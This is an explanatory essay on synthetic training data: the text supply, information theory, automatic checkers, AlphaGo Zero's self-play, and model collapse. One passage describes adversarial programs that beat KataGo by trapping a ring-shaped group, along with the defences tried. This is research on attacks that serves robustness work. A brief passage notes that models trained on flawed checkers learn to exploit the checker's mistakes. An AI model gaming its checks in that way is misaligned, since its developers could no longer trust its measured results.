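# Turning Computing Power into Training Data: Domains with Automatic Checks and the Reach of a Model's Own Samples

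## Why computing power does not automatically become training data

Synthetic data is training data that a model or program makes, rather than data from people or measurements of the world. AI developers increasingly rely on it because their computing power multiplies from year to year while the stock of human writing hardly grows. A language model can keep producing text as long as it has computing power, but whether another model can learn anything from that text depends on the subject and on how developers process the text before training.

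Pretraining on human text comes first. Developers gather a very large collection, most of it from the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (a token comes to about 0.8 of an English word). The model reads the beginning of a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. A training program compares these probabilities with the token that the author really wrote, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make that token more probable. The score to bring down is the loss, which Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write as an average over the whole collection:

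loss = average of −log p(token | the tokens before it)

A model that always gave the true token a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Perfect prediction would bring the loss to zero.

Pretraining produces a policy, which is a probability distribution over the model's outputs given an input. To sample an output, a program picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text to pick the next one. Two samples from the same input usually differ.

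Developers can train a model on its own samples, but without any selection, those samples give it nothing to correct. The model's probabilities already match the distribution that produced the text, so its expected loss on that text is as low as any model could make it. The model can only learn which samples happened to be drawn. Repeating this for many rounds without human text risks model collapse, in which rare material disappears from the model's output. For the model to improve, the samples have to be filtered before training, for example by a person who picks out the good ones or a program that tests them.

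Some form of training on model-generated outputs is now routine. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, reports that it pretrained its V4 models on text and then trained separate specialists for mathematics, programming and other fields. Each specialist first imitated worked examples and then practised by reinforcement learning, in which it produced answers, reward models scored them, and training made the high-scoring answers more probable. Finally, a single model learned to match the specialists through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

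### The supply of text

Researchers still use the estimate of the text supply from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which puts the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock excludes text too poor to train on and counts text more than once where a model can benefit from training on it again. Counting repeats raised the estimate by a factor of two to five, so the stock contains about 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text.

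DeepSeek trained the smaller of its two V4 models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. Either amount equals roughly a fifth to a half of all distinct text.

Demand for training text grows much faster than the supply. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts growth at fourfold a year for pretraining compute alone and 3% a year for web text. The need for text grows more slowly than compute because developers spend part of any increase in compute on larger models. Under the usual scaling laws, a hundred times more compute is best used with about ten times more text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) projects that the largest models of 2030 will take a thousand times more compute than those of 2025. By the same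 rule, they would need about 32 times more text. Applied to DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, that is roughly 1,000 trillion tokens, the top of the estimated range for the stock of text.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, measure the shortage by dividing the text available by the text that would make the best use of the compute. They put this ratio at around 10% for the next generation of frontier models. They assume that there is just about enough text today, which is rough, but it is hard to dispute that the ratio is falling. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), and that period has now begun. At a conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned of "peak data", saying "We have but one internet," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI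 co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*.

Surplus compute can be used to get more out of existing text, most simply by training on it several times. A 2023 experiment cited in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that up to about four passes work almost as well as fresh text, after which the gains fall off quickly. (The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes this repetition.) *Pre-training under infinite compute* tried stronger measures against memorisation, together with larger models and ensembles, which pool the predictions of several models. On a collection of 200 million tokens, the best combination needed about a fifth as much data as the standard recipe. Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict some passages with random tokens hidden from it, and estimated that this helped as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

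These gains are useful, but they happen only once. If compute grows fivefold a year, the need for text grows about 2.2-fold a year, so a fivefold gain covers two years of growth. A developer who expects compute to keep growing after that needs new data. It is also unclear how much of the gain would remain at full scale, since both experiments used collections about a hundred thousand times smaller than DeepSeek's.

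### Quantity, quality and coverage

"New data" can mean several things. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates three needs:

- **Quantity** is more data of a kind that the developer already has, such as more Wikipedia articles, or more programming exercises at the same level of difficulty.
- **Quality** is data that teaches the same skills to a higher standard. Forethought's example is a collection of expert step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems.
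- **Coverage** is data on knowledge and skills that the collection lacks: how to operate the machines in a factory, say, or how an analyst builds a financial model in Excel, where the collection holds only finished spreadsheets.

Raw samples are close to worthless for training the model that wrote them, for the reason given above, even though they take relatively little compute to produce. Generating a token takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on one, so a developer could generate enough samples to double a training set with only about a third of the compute needed to train on the original set.

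Most effort now goes into improving data quality. Forethought argues that developers have so far done this by extraction, first filtering the web for its better parts and then paying people for more. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Extraction relies on skill that already exists in people or in what they have made, so it can't raise quality beyond what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. Above that ceiling, AI systems have to construct better data than any they have seen, for instance by thinking much longer about each example.

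Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it. Its main reason is that it is easier for people and programs to set a hard problem and check an answer than to solve the problem. This is plainly true of some problems, since an equation or a computer program is easy to test. It is much less obvious for a business strategy or a novel. Forethought does not say how widely the claim holds, though much depends on it.

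Gaps in coverage seem to be the data problem that computation is least able to fix. If no text in the collection describes a certain machine, it is hard to see how sampling from a model trained on the collection could reveal which of the machine's levers jams.

### What computation can add

Information theory has an exact version of that worry, the data processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X the text that people have collected, and Y anything that a computer makes from X. The mutual information I(X;W) measures, in bits, how much X reduces the uncertainty about W. The inequality is

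I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

Processing X cannot yield more information about W than X already contains. Suppose W is a coin toss and X is a newspaper report of the toss that is right nine times in ten. The report contains about 0.53 bits of information about the toss, out of a possible one bit. An editor can have a model rephrase the report a thousand times, summarise the versions and train a second model on the summaries, but the limit is still 0.53 bits. A report from a second, independent witness would raise the limit because it would add new information about the toss.

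The objection to synthetic data is that a model's samples cannot add information missing from its training text. The model's parameters come from that text, and its samples come from its parameters, so if the text does not record which horse won a race, the samples will not either. The random draws used in sampling are not an outside source of information, because they normally come from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic program whose output only looks random.

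The inequality is a proven theorem, but how much of the value of training data it describes is open to dispute. The essayist Gwern, in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025), distinguishes two things that old model outputs may carry for a new model. One is added information. When a person looks through 1,024 samples and keeps the best, the choice adds up to ten bits, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. The inequality allows this because the person is a new source of information.

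The other thing is added computation. Gwern's example is Stockfish, a chess program that searches through enormous numbers of possible continuations. A developer can have Stockfish play many games and train a language model on the records, and the model then plays decent fast chess without searching. Everything in the records follows from the rules of chess, so a short program with unlimited time could derive every move. A real model has limited time, and the records give it the results of work it could not have done on the spot. Similarly, when a developer samples many answers from a model, keeps the best and trains the model on it, the model learns to produce in one attempt what used to take many.

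The inequality describes an observer with unlimited computing power. For that observer, the rules of chess and a library of perfect games contain the same information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) redefine information for an observer with limited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from only the rules and games against itself. Its parameters take up megabytes, yet standard theory implies that they contain almost no information.

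Their construction starts from a time limit T. Consider all programs P that can, within T steps, both draw a sample and state the probability of any given outcome. Any such program can serve to compress some data X. The compressed description then has two parts: the program itself, with a length of |P| bits, and the bits that specify the data once the program is known, on average E[log 1/P(X)]. Let Q be the program that makes the sum of the two parts smallest. Then

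epiplexity: S_T(X) = |Q|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log 1/Q(X)]

Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can extract from the data. Time-bounded entropy is the amount of information that still looks like noise to that observer. A string of fair coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program for it is the trivial one that assigns every outcome the same probability. A string that just repeats 01 has little of either.

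Under these definitions, a deterministic program can create information. Finzi and colleagues prove this for the pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed of k bits into a long string of n bits. The string's entropy is still k in Shannon's classical theory, but it is close to n for an observer limited to polynomial time (roughly, any practical amount of computing). Nearly all of this new information is noise, however. The string's epiplexity stays close to constant, and a model trained on it would learn almost nothing.

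One experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows how much depends on the process that makes the data. They used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each either 0 or 1, that change in steps. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. For each of three rules, they started with random rows of 64 cells, ran the rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the starting row, on a dataset of 100 million tokens.

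| Rule | What the 48 steps produce | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | a simple periodic pattern | low | low | the loss falls quickly to its best value |
| 30 | a row that no cheap method can predict | maximal | none | the loss does not move |
| 54 | a mix of noise and recurring structures | medium | high | the loss keeps falling slowly as compute grows |

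Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps only shift the row sideways, and a model learns this immediately. The other two rules have descriptions no longer than rule 15's. In all three cases the starting row completely determines the final row, so the final row gives the unlimited observer no new information. The computer does the same amount of work for each rule, but the limited learner finds plenty to learn in one of them.

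This answers the objection only in principle. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from how neural networks train. Their simplest method, which they acknowledge is not rigorous, measures the area between the loss curve and its final level. They also stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure helps with any other task, so a model that has mastered rule 54 may be no better at mathematics. They prove only that data exists with epiplexity on the order of the logarithm of its length, far less than ordinary text seems to hold.

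Computation meets the three needs unevenly. Where a short set of rules settles everything, as in chess or formal logic, it can supply coverage too, because every position and every theorem follows from the rules. Computation cannot supply facts that somebody still has to observe.

### Checkers

A learner also needs a way to tell valuable output from the rest. A checker, also called a verifier, is a procedure that automatically decides whether an output is correct. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, write it as a function R(x, y), which takes a question x and an answer y and returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

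Checkers are useful because checking an answer often takes far less work than finding one. Factoring 8,633 by trying primes in order takes 24 divisions, the last by 89, while checking that 89 × 97 equals 8,633 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a test suite checks code, and a proof assistant checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. A checkable domain is a field with a reliable checker that takes little computing power to run.

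With a checker, computing power turns into data at a definite rate. If a fraction s of a model's samples is correct, getting one correct example takes 1/s samples on average. That means four samples if one in four is correct, and a million if one in a million is, which takes a lot of computing power but is possible for a developer with enough chips. Without a checker, those million samples still contain one correct answer on average, but nobody knows which it is.

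A checker's reliability matters more when correct answers are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and one in every thousand wrong answers. If a quarter of the samples are correct, almost all the accepted answers are correct. If only one sample in a million is correct, the checker accepts about a thousand wrong answers for every correct one, and a model trained on them learns mostly to exploit the checker's mistakes.

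A checker may contribute information or computation, in Gwern's terms. Picking one sample out of a million amounts to about 20 bits. If the checker applies the rules of arithmetic, it contributes computation, because an observer with unlimited computing power could have worked out those bits in advance. A checker that runs a chemical reaction and observes the result contributes information, since the bits come from the world.

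### Support and practical support

A checker can only pass what the model produces, so researchers also disagree about whether a model that learns from its own samples can ever do more than it could before. They frame this in terms of support, the set of outputs to which a model gives a probability above zero. The question is whether training on samples from the starting model (the model before a round of training) can yield a model that produces outputs outside the starting model's support.

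Taken literally the question is empty. A language model computes a score z for every token and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which divides e^z for each token by the sum of e^z over all tokens. Since e^z is positive for every finite z, no token ever gets a probability of exactly zero, and neither does any finite sequence of tokens that the rules of generation permit. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives a positive probability to a correct proof of every theorem whose proof fits into its window of text. Nobody would say that GPT-2 can prove them. (Developers often cut off the least likely tokens when they sample, and some outputs then do become impossible. Wu and colleagues take such settings into account by working with the probabilities after the cut.)

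The useful notion is practical support: the outputs, or the solved problems, that a policy reaches within a stated number of samples. Wu and colleagues count a question as inside what they call empirical support if at least one of the sampled answers passes the checker. Let s be the chance that a single sample is correct, adding up all the different ways of being correct. The chance that k independent samples all fail is (1−s)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

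1 − (1−s)^k

Researchers call the probability that at least one of k samples succeeds pass@k. If each independent sample has a one-in-a-million chance s of succeeding, a thousand samples give at least one success with a probability of about 0.1%, and a million samples with a probability of about 63%. Reaching 95% requires (1−s)^k = 0.05, so k = log 0.05 / log(1−s), which is about 3 million.

| Chance that one sample is correct | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one success | Chance of at least one success in 8,192 samples |
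|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 56% |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 0.8% |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 0.0008% |

The last column uses 8,192 because that is the largest number of samples that Wu and colleagues drew per question in mathematics. They calculate that 8,192 samples without a success show, with 95% confidence, only that s is below about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. The true value could be one in 3,000 or one in a trillion, so saying that the starting model never solved a problem means only that it didn't solve it within the number of samples drawn.

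If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. A developer who draws a thousand samples for this problem will almost certainly find that the checker rejects every one, which leaves no correct example to train on. But the model may meet the same kinds of step in easier problems, where it sometimes succeeds. If training on those successes raises its rate from 50% to 80% per step, its chance of getting all 20 right rises to more than one in a hundred, which puts the problem within practical reach. Only experiments can show whether models really carry their gains over in this way.

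Two claims can therefore be tested. The first is that computing power turns into useful training data only where a checker exists. A model that improved markedly from its own samples in a field where no program can judge the answers would count against it. The second is that the data cannot go beyond the practical support of the model that made it, meaning the answers that model has a realistic chance of producing. A trained model that reliably solves problems its starting model never solved in a very large number of attempts would count against this claim.

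## Go and chess: programs that learned from games against themselves

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned first from records of human games and then from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games. It started with random moves and learned by self-play, which means training on games against copies of itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

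### One round of training

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search program. Given a position s, the network returns a probability p for each move, which is its policy, and a value v between −1 and 1, its estimate of the result for the player to move. Training repeats five steps:

1. The program plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. A simulation follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the value into the record of every move that led there.
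2. The program counts the simulations that went through each available move. A move's share of the count is its search probability π. For the first 30 moves of a game the program draws its move at random according to π, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the move with the most visits.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. The program stores every position together with its π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.
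4. A training program adjusts the network's parameters θ so that p comes closer to π and v closer to z.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the production of games.

The quantity that step 4 reduces is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over all moves a. The squared term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, and the term with the constant c keeps the parameters small. The sum is the same loss as in the pretraining of language models, except that the network learns to predict the moves that its own search preferred instead of a human author's next token.

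That only helps if the search plays better than the network alone. Silver and colleagues measured the difference on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. After 40 days of training, the network was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it just played its most probable move. The AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144, but it needed a search on 176 graphics processors. Training on the results of millions of searches had produced a network that could play at roughly that level by evaluating each position once.

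### How an unlikely move becomes the preferred one

A program that learns from its own games could easily get stuck. If its network gives a strong move almost no probability, the program will hardly ever play the move, and so it will never find out that the move is strong. Whether this happens in AlphaGo Zero depends on how a simulation chooses its path. At each position s, it takes the move a with the highest sum

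Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

- Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a. It starts at 0.
- P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the network gave the move before any search.
- N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move so far, and Σ_b N(s,b) is the total for all moves in the position.
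- c_puct is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

U is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely visited. It shrinks each time the search visits the move and grows when the search visits other moves.

Suppose a position has two moves worth considering, A and B. The network gives A a prior of 0.99 and B a prior of 0.01, but the positions after B are worth 0.5 on average and those after A only 0.1. This example sets c_puct to 1, since Silver and colleagues do not state their value. After 100 simulations, all through A, the sum for A is 0.1 + 0.99 × 10/101, or about 0.2, and the sum for B is 0.01 × 10, or 0.1. After 260 simulations both sums are about 0.161, with B very slightly ahead, so simulation 261 tries B and finds a value of 0.5, which raises B's sum to 0.58. A's sum stays below 0.26 from then on, so B gets all the remaining simulations. The final count is 260 visits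 for A and 1,340 for B, so the network's training target for B is 0.84, up from a prior of 0.01.

The search could do this only because B was on its list. AlphaGo Zero's programmers gave it the rules of Go, which determine the legal moves in every position, and excluded none of those moves. Earlier programs had excluded some that are nearly always bad, such as filling in one's own last safe points.

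Being on the list is not enough when the prior is very low. With the same values as above, a move with a prior of one in ten thousand would wait for about a million simulations, and AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600. Silver and colleagues therefore added noise to the priors at the position where the program has to move:

P(s,a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

Here η is a random set of probabilities that add up to one. They drew it from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which puts most of the weight on a few moves and almost none on the rest. Over millions of games, though, nearly every kind of move gets a large share at some point. The table shows when the search in the example first tries B, both without noise and when B draws a share of 0.2.

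| Network's probability for B | First tried without noise, after | First tried with noise, after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 260 simulations | 25 simulations |
| 0.001 | about 12,000 simulations | about 30 simulations |
| 0.0001 | about 1 million simulations | about 30 simulations |

If B turns out to be bad, its low Q soon sends the search back to A, so the noise costs little.

The example favours B, because the network's first evaluation of the resulting position is accurate. Suppose this evaluation is wrong too, at −0.2. Without noise, B's second visit would then come only after about 4,000 simulations. A search can correct a bad prior with fairly little computation, but it can fail to correct a bad prior combined with a bad evaluation.

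### The results

AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million games. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and produced 29 million. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. During training, the new program rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that human players have worked out over centuries, then shifted toward some variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, surprisingly late.

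AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped the contest between old and new networks and stopped using the symmetries of the Go board, which chess does not have. They ran 800 simulations per move and scaled the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games.

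Most of the computing power went into making data. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. Each move in a game took about 800 evaluations of the network, and this extra computation made the training examples better than the network's own guesses.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a final evaluation in which AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. It examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and still beat Stockfish when given a tenth of the thinking time. The two programs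 ran on different kinds of hardware, so equal time does not mean equal computing power. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

These results count against the claim that a model cannot learn to do what it practically never did before. AlphaGo Zero's starting network played at random. Even if one legal move in ten were good enough at every turn, a random player would get through 200 moves without a bad one about once in 10^200 games. No feasible number of samples from that network would have contained a game as good as those AlphaGo Zero played three days later.

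The program never needed such a sample, though, because it could improve through slightly better moves here and there, which the search could find. Self-play also guarantees a usable result at every level of skill, because one side wins even when a weak Go player faces its own copy. Since the opponent is a copy, it gets stronger at the same rate as the learner.

However, the network learned from examples produced with the help of search, not from its own raw samples. The network and search together play much better than the network alone. The claim about practical support could still hold for a model with no search or other way to improve on its first guesses.

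### Positions that self-play missed

A computer could in principle generate every position in Go, but a self-play program trains only on the positions it reaches, and some of the others turned out to matter.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learns by the same kind of self-play as AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. To predict the replies, its search queried KataGo's network, but it could not see the network's parameters. Because the adversary would have learned little from losing every game, they started training it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

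The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues fixed this weakness with a hand-written rule about when to pass. They then repeated the attack, and the new adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

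This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. At ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on good home hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, which Wang and colleagues took as evidence that it exploits a specific weakness in KataGo. One of them, a strong player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The same player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

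In idealised versions, self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But in KataGo's games against itself, neither side tries to capture a ring, so positions in which a ring is in danger rarely occur and the network never learns to evaluate them. As in the example above, it then gives the decisive moves a low prior and misjudges the positions that follow.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, reports that by May 2023 KataGo was beating the original adversary in 94.1% of games, even without search. But after some further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations.

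Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **More training on hand-made positions.** A new cyclic adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 simulations. Another adversary won 91% at 512 simulations with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. The developers added positions from both attacks, and yet another cyclic adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 simulations.
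- **An arms race.** In nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the latest KataGo. The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations, after using about a quarter as much computing power as the defence.
- **A different type of network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that Go programs normally use. Cyclic attacks beat it too.

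The defences did make attacks harder. *Iterated adversarial training*, a later page of the same website, shows that a fresh adversary won 81% of games at 512 simulations against the program that had gone through the arms race, but only 4% at 4,096. The defended programs still failed to learn the general idea behind the attacks. Each new attack was a variation on the ring that a human would find no harder to answer than the last. The type of network has been ruled out as the cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a player that meets only its equal in strength and style has little reason to explore. These experiments do not cover the stronger network that the KataGo project released in April 2026.

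The attacks show a gap in the training data more than a limit on what computation can find. The adversary also came from computing power and the rules of Go. It found the rings because its training rewarded beating one particular opponent, which ordinary self-play does not do.

### Could human games have been enough?

Go is also a test case for what self-play adds to human data. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Vladimir Nesov, who both write about AI, argued online over whether a language model could reach AlphaZero's level by training only on human games from before 2014, when no program played at the level of top professionals.

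Gietelink Oldenziel thinks a model trained only on human games might become slightly better than the best human, but would not improve beyond that. Such training teaches the model to predict what humans would play, and repeating it on the same games would not push the model any further.

Nesov replies that different players know different things, and a model that predicts all of them well has to learn what each of them knows. A little further training could then get the model to use all of this knowledge at once. Nesov concedes that the surviving games may be too few, but he expects that with many more games by similar players at the same level, a developer could turn the model into a superhuman player without much more training.

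In an experiment with AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games from an online Go server. It correctly predicted professionals' moves in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. However, when both networks played with search, the self-play network overtook it within the first day of training. This result fits Gietelink Oldenziel's view of what imitation teaches, but it does not refute Nesov's prediction, which is about a far larger collection of games followed by further training.

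AlphaGo Master is closer to the procedure Nesov has in mind, since it started from human games and then improved through self-play until it beat every professional it faced. But the self-play took a lot of time and computing power and produced new knowledge, so Master's success cannot show that the human games already contained what was needed.

The two positions are also partly compatible. Pooling human knowledge could well produce a player better than any single human, which is all that "superhuman" requires. Reaching AlphaZero's level would also require any techniques in its play that no human had found, and the new corner sequences suggest that there are some. How much of its strength depends on such techniques is unknown.

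### What language lacks

Three features of board games made all this possible, and ordinary language has none of them.

Games have an exact simulator. AlphaGo Zero can look 20 moves ahead because the rules determine the board after each move. A model planning a negotiation can only estimate how the other side will answer, and its estimates come from the same network whose mistakes the search is supposed to correct.

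A Go position has at most 362 legal moves, counting the pass, so 1,600 simulations could try each one several times. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens at each step, and a single token is rarely worth evaluating by itself. A search over whole sentences would have far more options.

A game ends with an undisputed score. Formal proofs can be checked in a similar way by a proof assistant, which DeepMind's AlphaProof uses for training, but most writing has no such check. The essay *Self-Play By Analogy* argues that this makes self-play in language likely to go wrong. Isolated chess players should end up with much the same strategies as everyone else, because bad strategies lose. But an isolated community that shares a language with the outside world develops a dialect, because nothing keeps its speech in line with everyone else's. The essay predicts that a language model talking to itself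 would drift in the same way and grow more confident in its existing errors. This is an analogy with human groups, not an experiment, and it applies least to tasks that a program can score.

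## Training on text that models wrote or rewrote

A developer who trains on model-written history essays or repair manuals has no automatic way to check them. The best-known result about such training is model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text that the previous one had written, and the models got worse.

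### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained the next model on that collection, had it generate another, and repeated the process.

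They measured each model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m started at 115 and fell to 34 after training on the real articles. Later models, trained on generated text, scored 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of black-tailed, white-tailed and blue-tailed jackrabbits. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly.

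Rare content disappears first because a finite sample can miss it entirely. Suppose a word makes up one in a million of the words in a text, and the next model trains on a sample of a million words. The chance that the word never appears in the sample is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. For a word ten times as common, the chance is about 0.005%. If the next model copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, a missing word has a probability of zero from then on and cannot come back. (A real language model would still give it a tiny probability, but the word would hardly ever turn up again.)

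The spread of a set of numbers shrinks in a similar way. Take a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with variance σ². Draw n numbers from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n numbers from that one, and repeat. The simplest fit uses the sample's own mean and the average squared distance from that mean. The numbers lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so each fit slightly underestimates the variance:

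expected variance after k generations = (1 − 1/n)^k · σ²

With 100 numbers per generation, on average 0.99^100 of the variance, or about 37%, remains after 100 generations. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero in the long run. With this correction, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, and a long product of such factors is almost always close to zero.

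By the same formula, losing the same share of the variance takes a million generations when each generation has a million numbers. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) derives the rates for several simple distributions and similarly concludes that collapse could be very slow for models that learn from large samples, as long as they fit their data nearly as well as possible.

OPT-125m got much worse within a few generations, so chance omissions were probably not the main cause. Small models fit their data imperfectly. These models also wrote with beam search, which leaves out unusual wording from the start because it looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random.

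### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

The worst results come from experiments that discard all the human text after the first generation. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* points out that no developer does this.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether keeping the old text when adding model-written text changes the result of repeated training. The experiment used models of 9 million to 125 million parameters and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories totaling 470 million tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so even the "real" data came from models. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model trained either on that collection alone or on the original stories and all the collections written so far. The loss on the original stories rose over the rounds when new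 text replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the new text was added to the old.

Adding text also gives later models more to train on, which could have explained the difference. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old text with ever larger collections of artificial text. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

For linear regression, they could calculate the effect exactly. Each round fits a model with d inputs to T noisy data points, and the fitted model then generates the data for the next round. If c is the error of the first model, which learned from real data, then

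error after n rounds, replacing = c · n

error after n rounds, adding = c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ c · π²/6

where c = σ²d / (T − d − 1) and σ² is the variance of the noise. When data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the training set, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. After 100 rounds, replacing the data multiplies the original error by 100, and adding to it multiplies the error by about 1.63.

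A bounded error is still larger than the original one. In the same series of experiments, models that generate faces slowly got worse even when the data accumulated, and stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulation can bring in so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained on the real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes a stronger remedy, which is to add new real data in every round.

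Some theoretical results sound much more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Position* (2026), a paper on what model collapse means for languages with little text online, puts the harmful share at around 1%. These results apply when the synthetic share stays fixed as the training set grows. If the text in that share is slightly wrong, adding more of the same mixture cannot remove the error it causes. But the remaining error may be small, and a developer who has run out of human text does not have a purely human collection of the same size to use instead.

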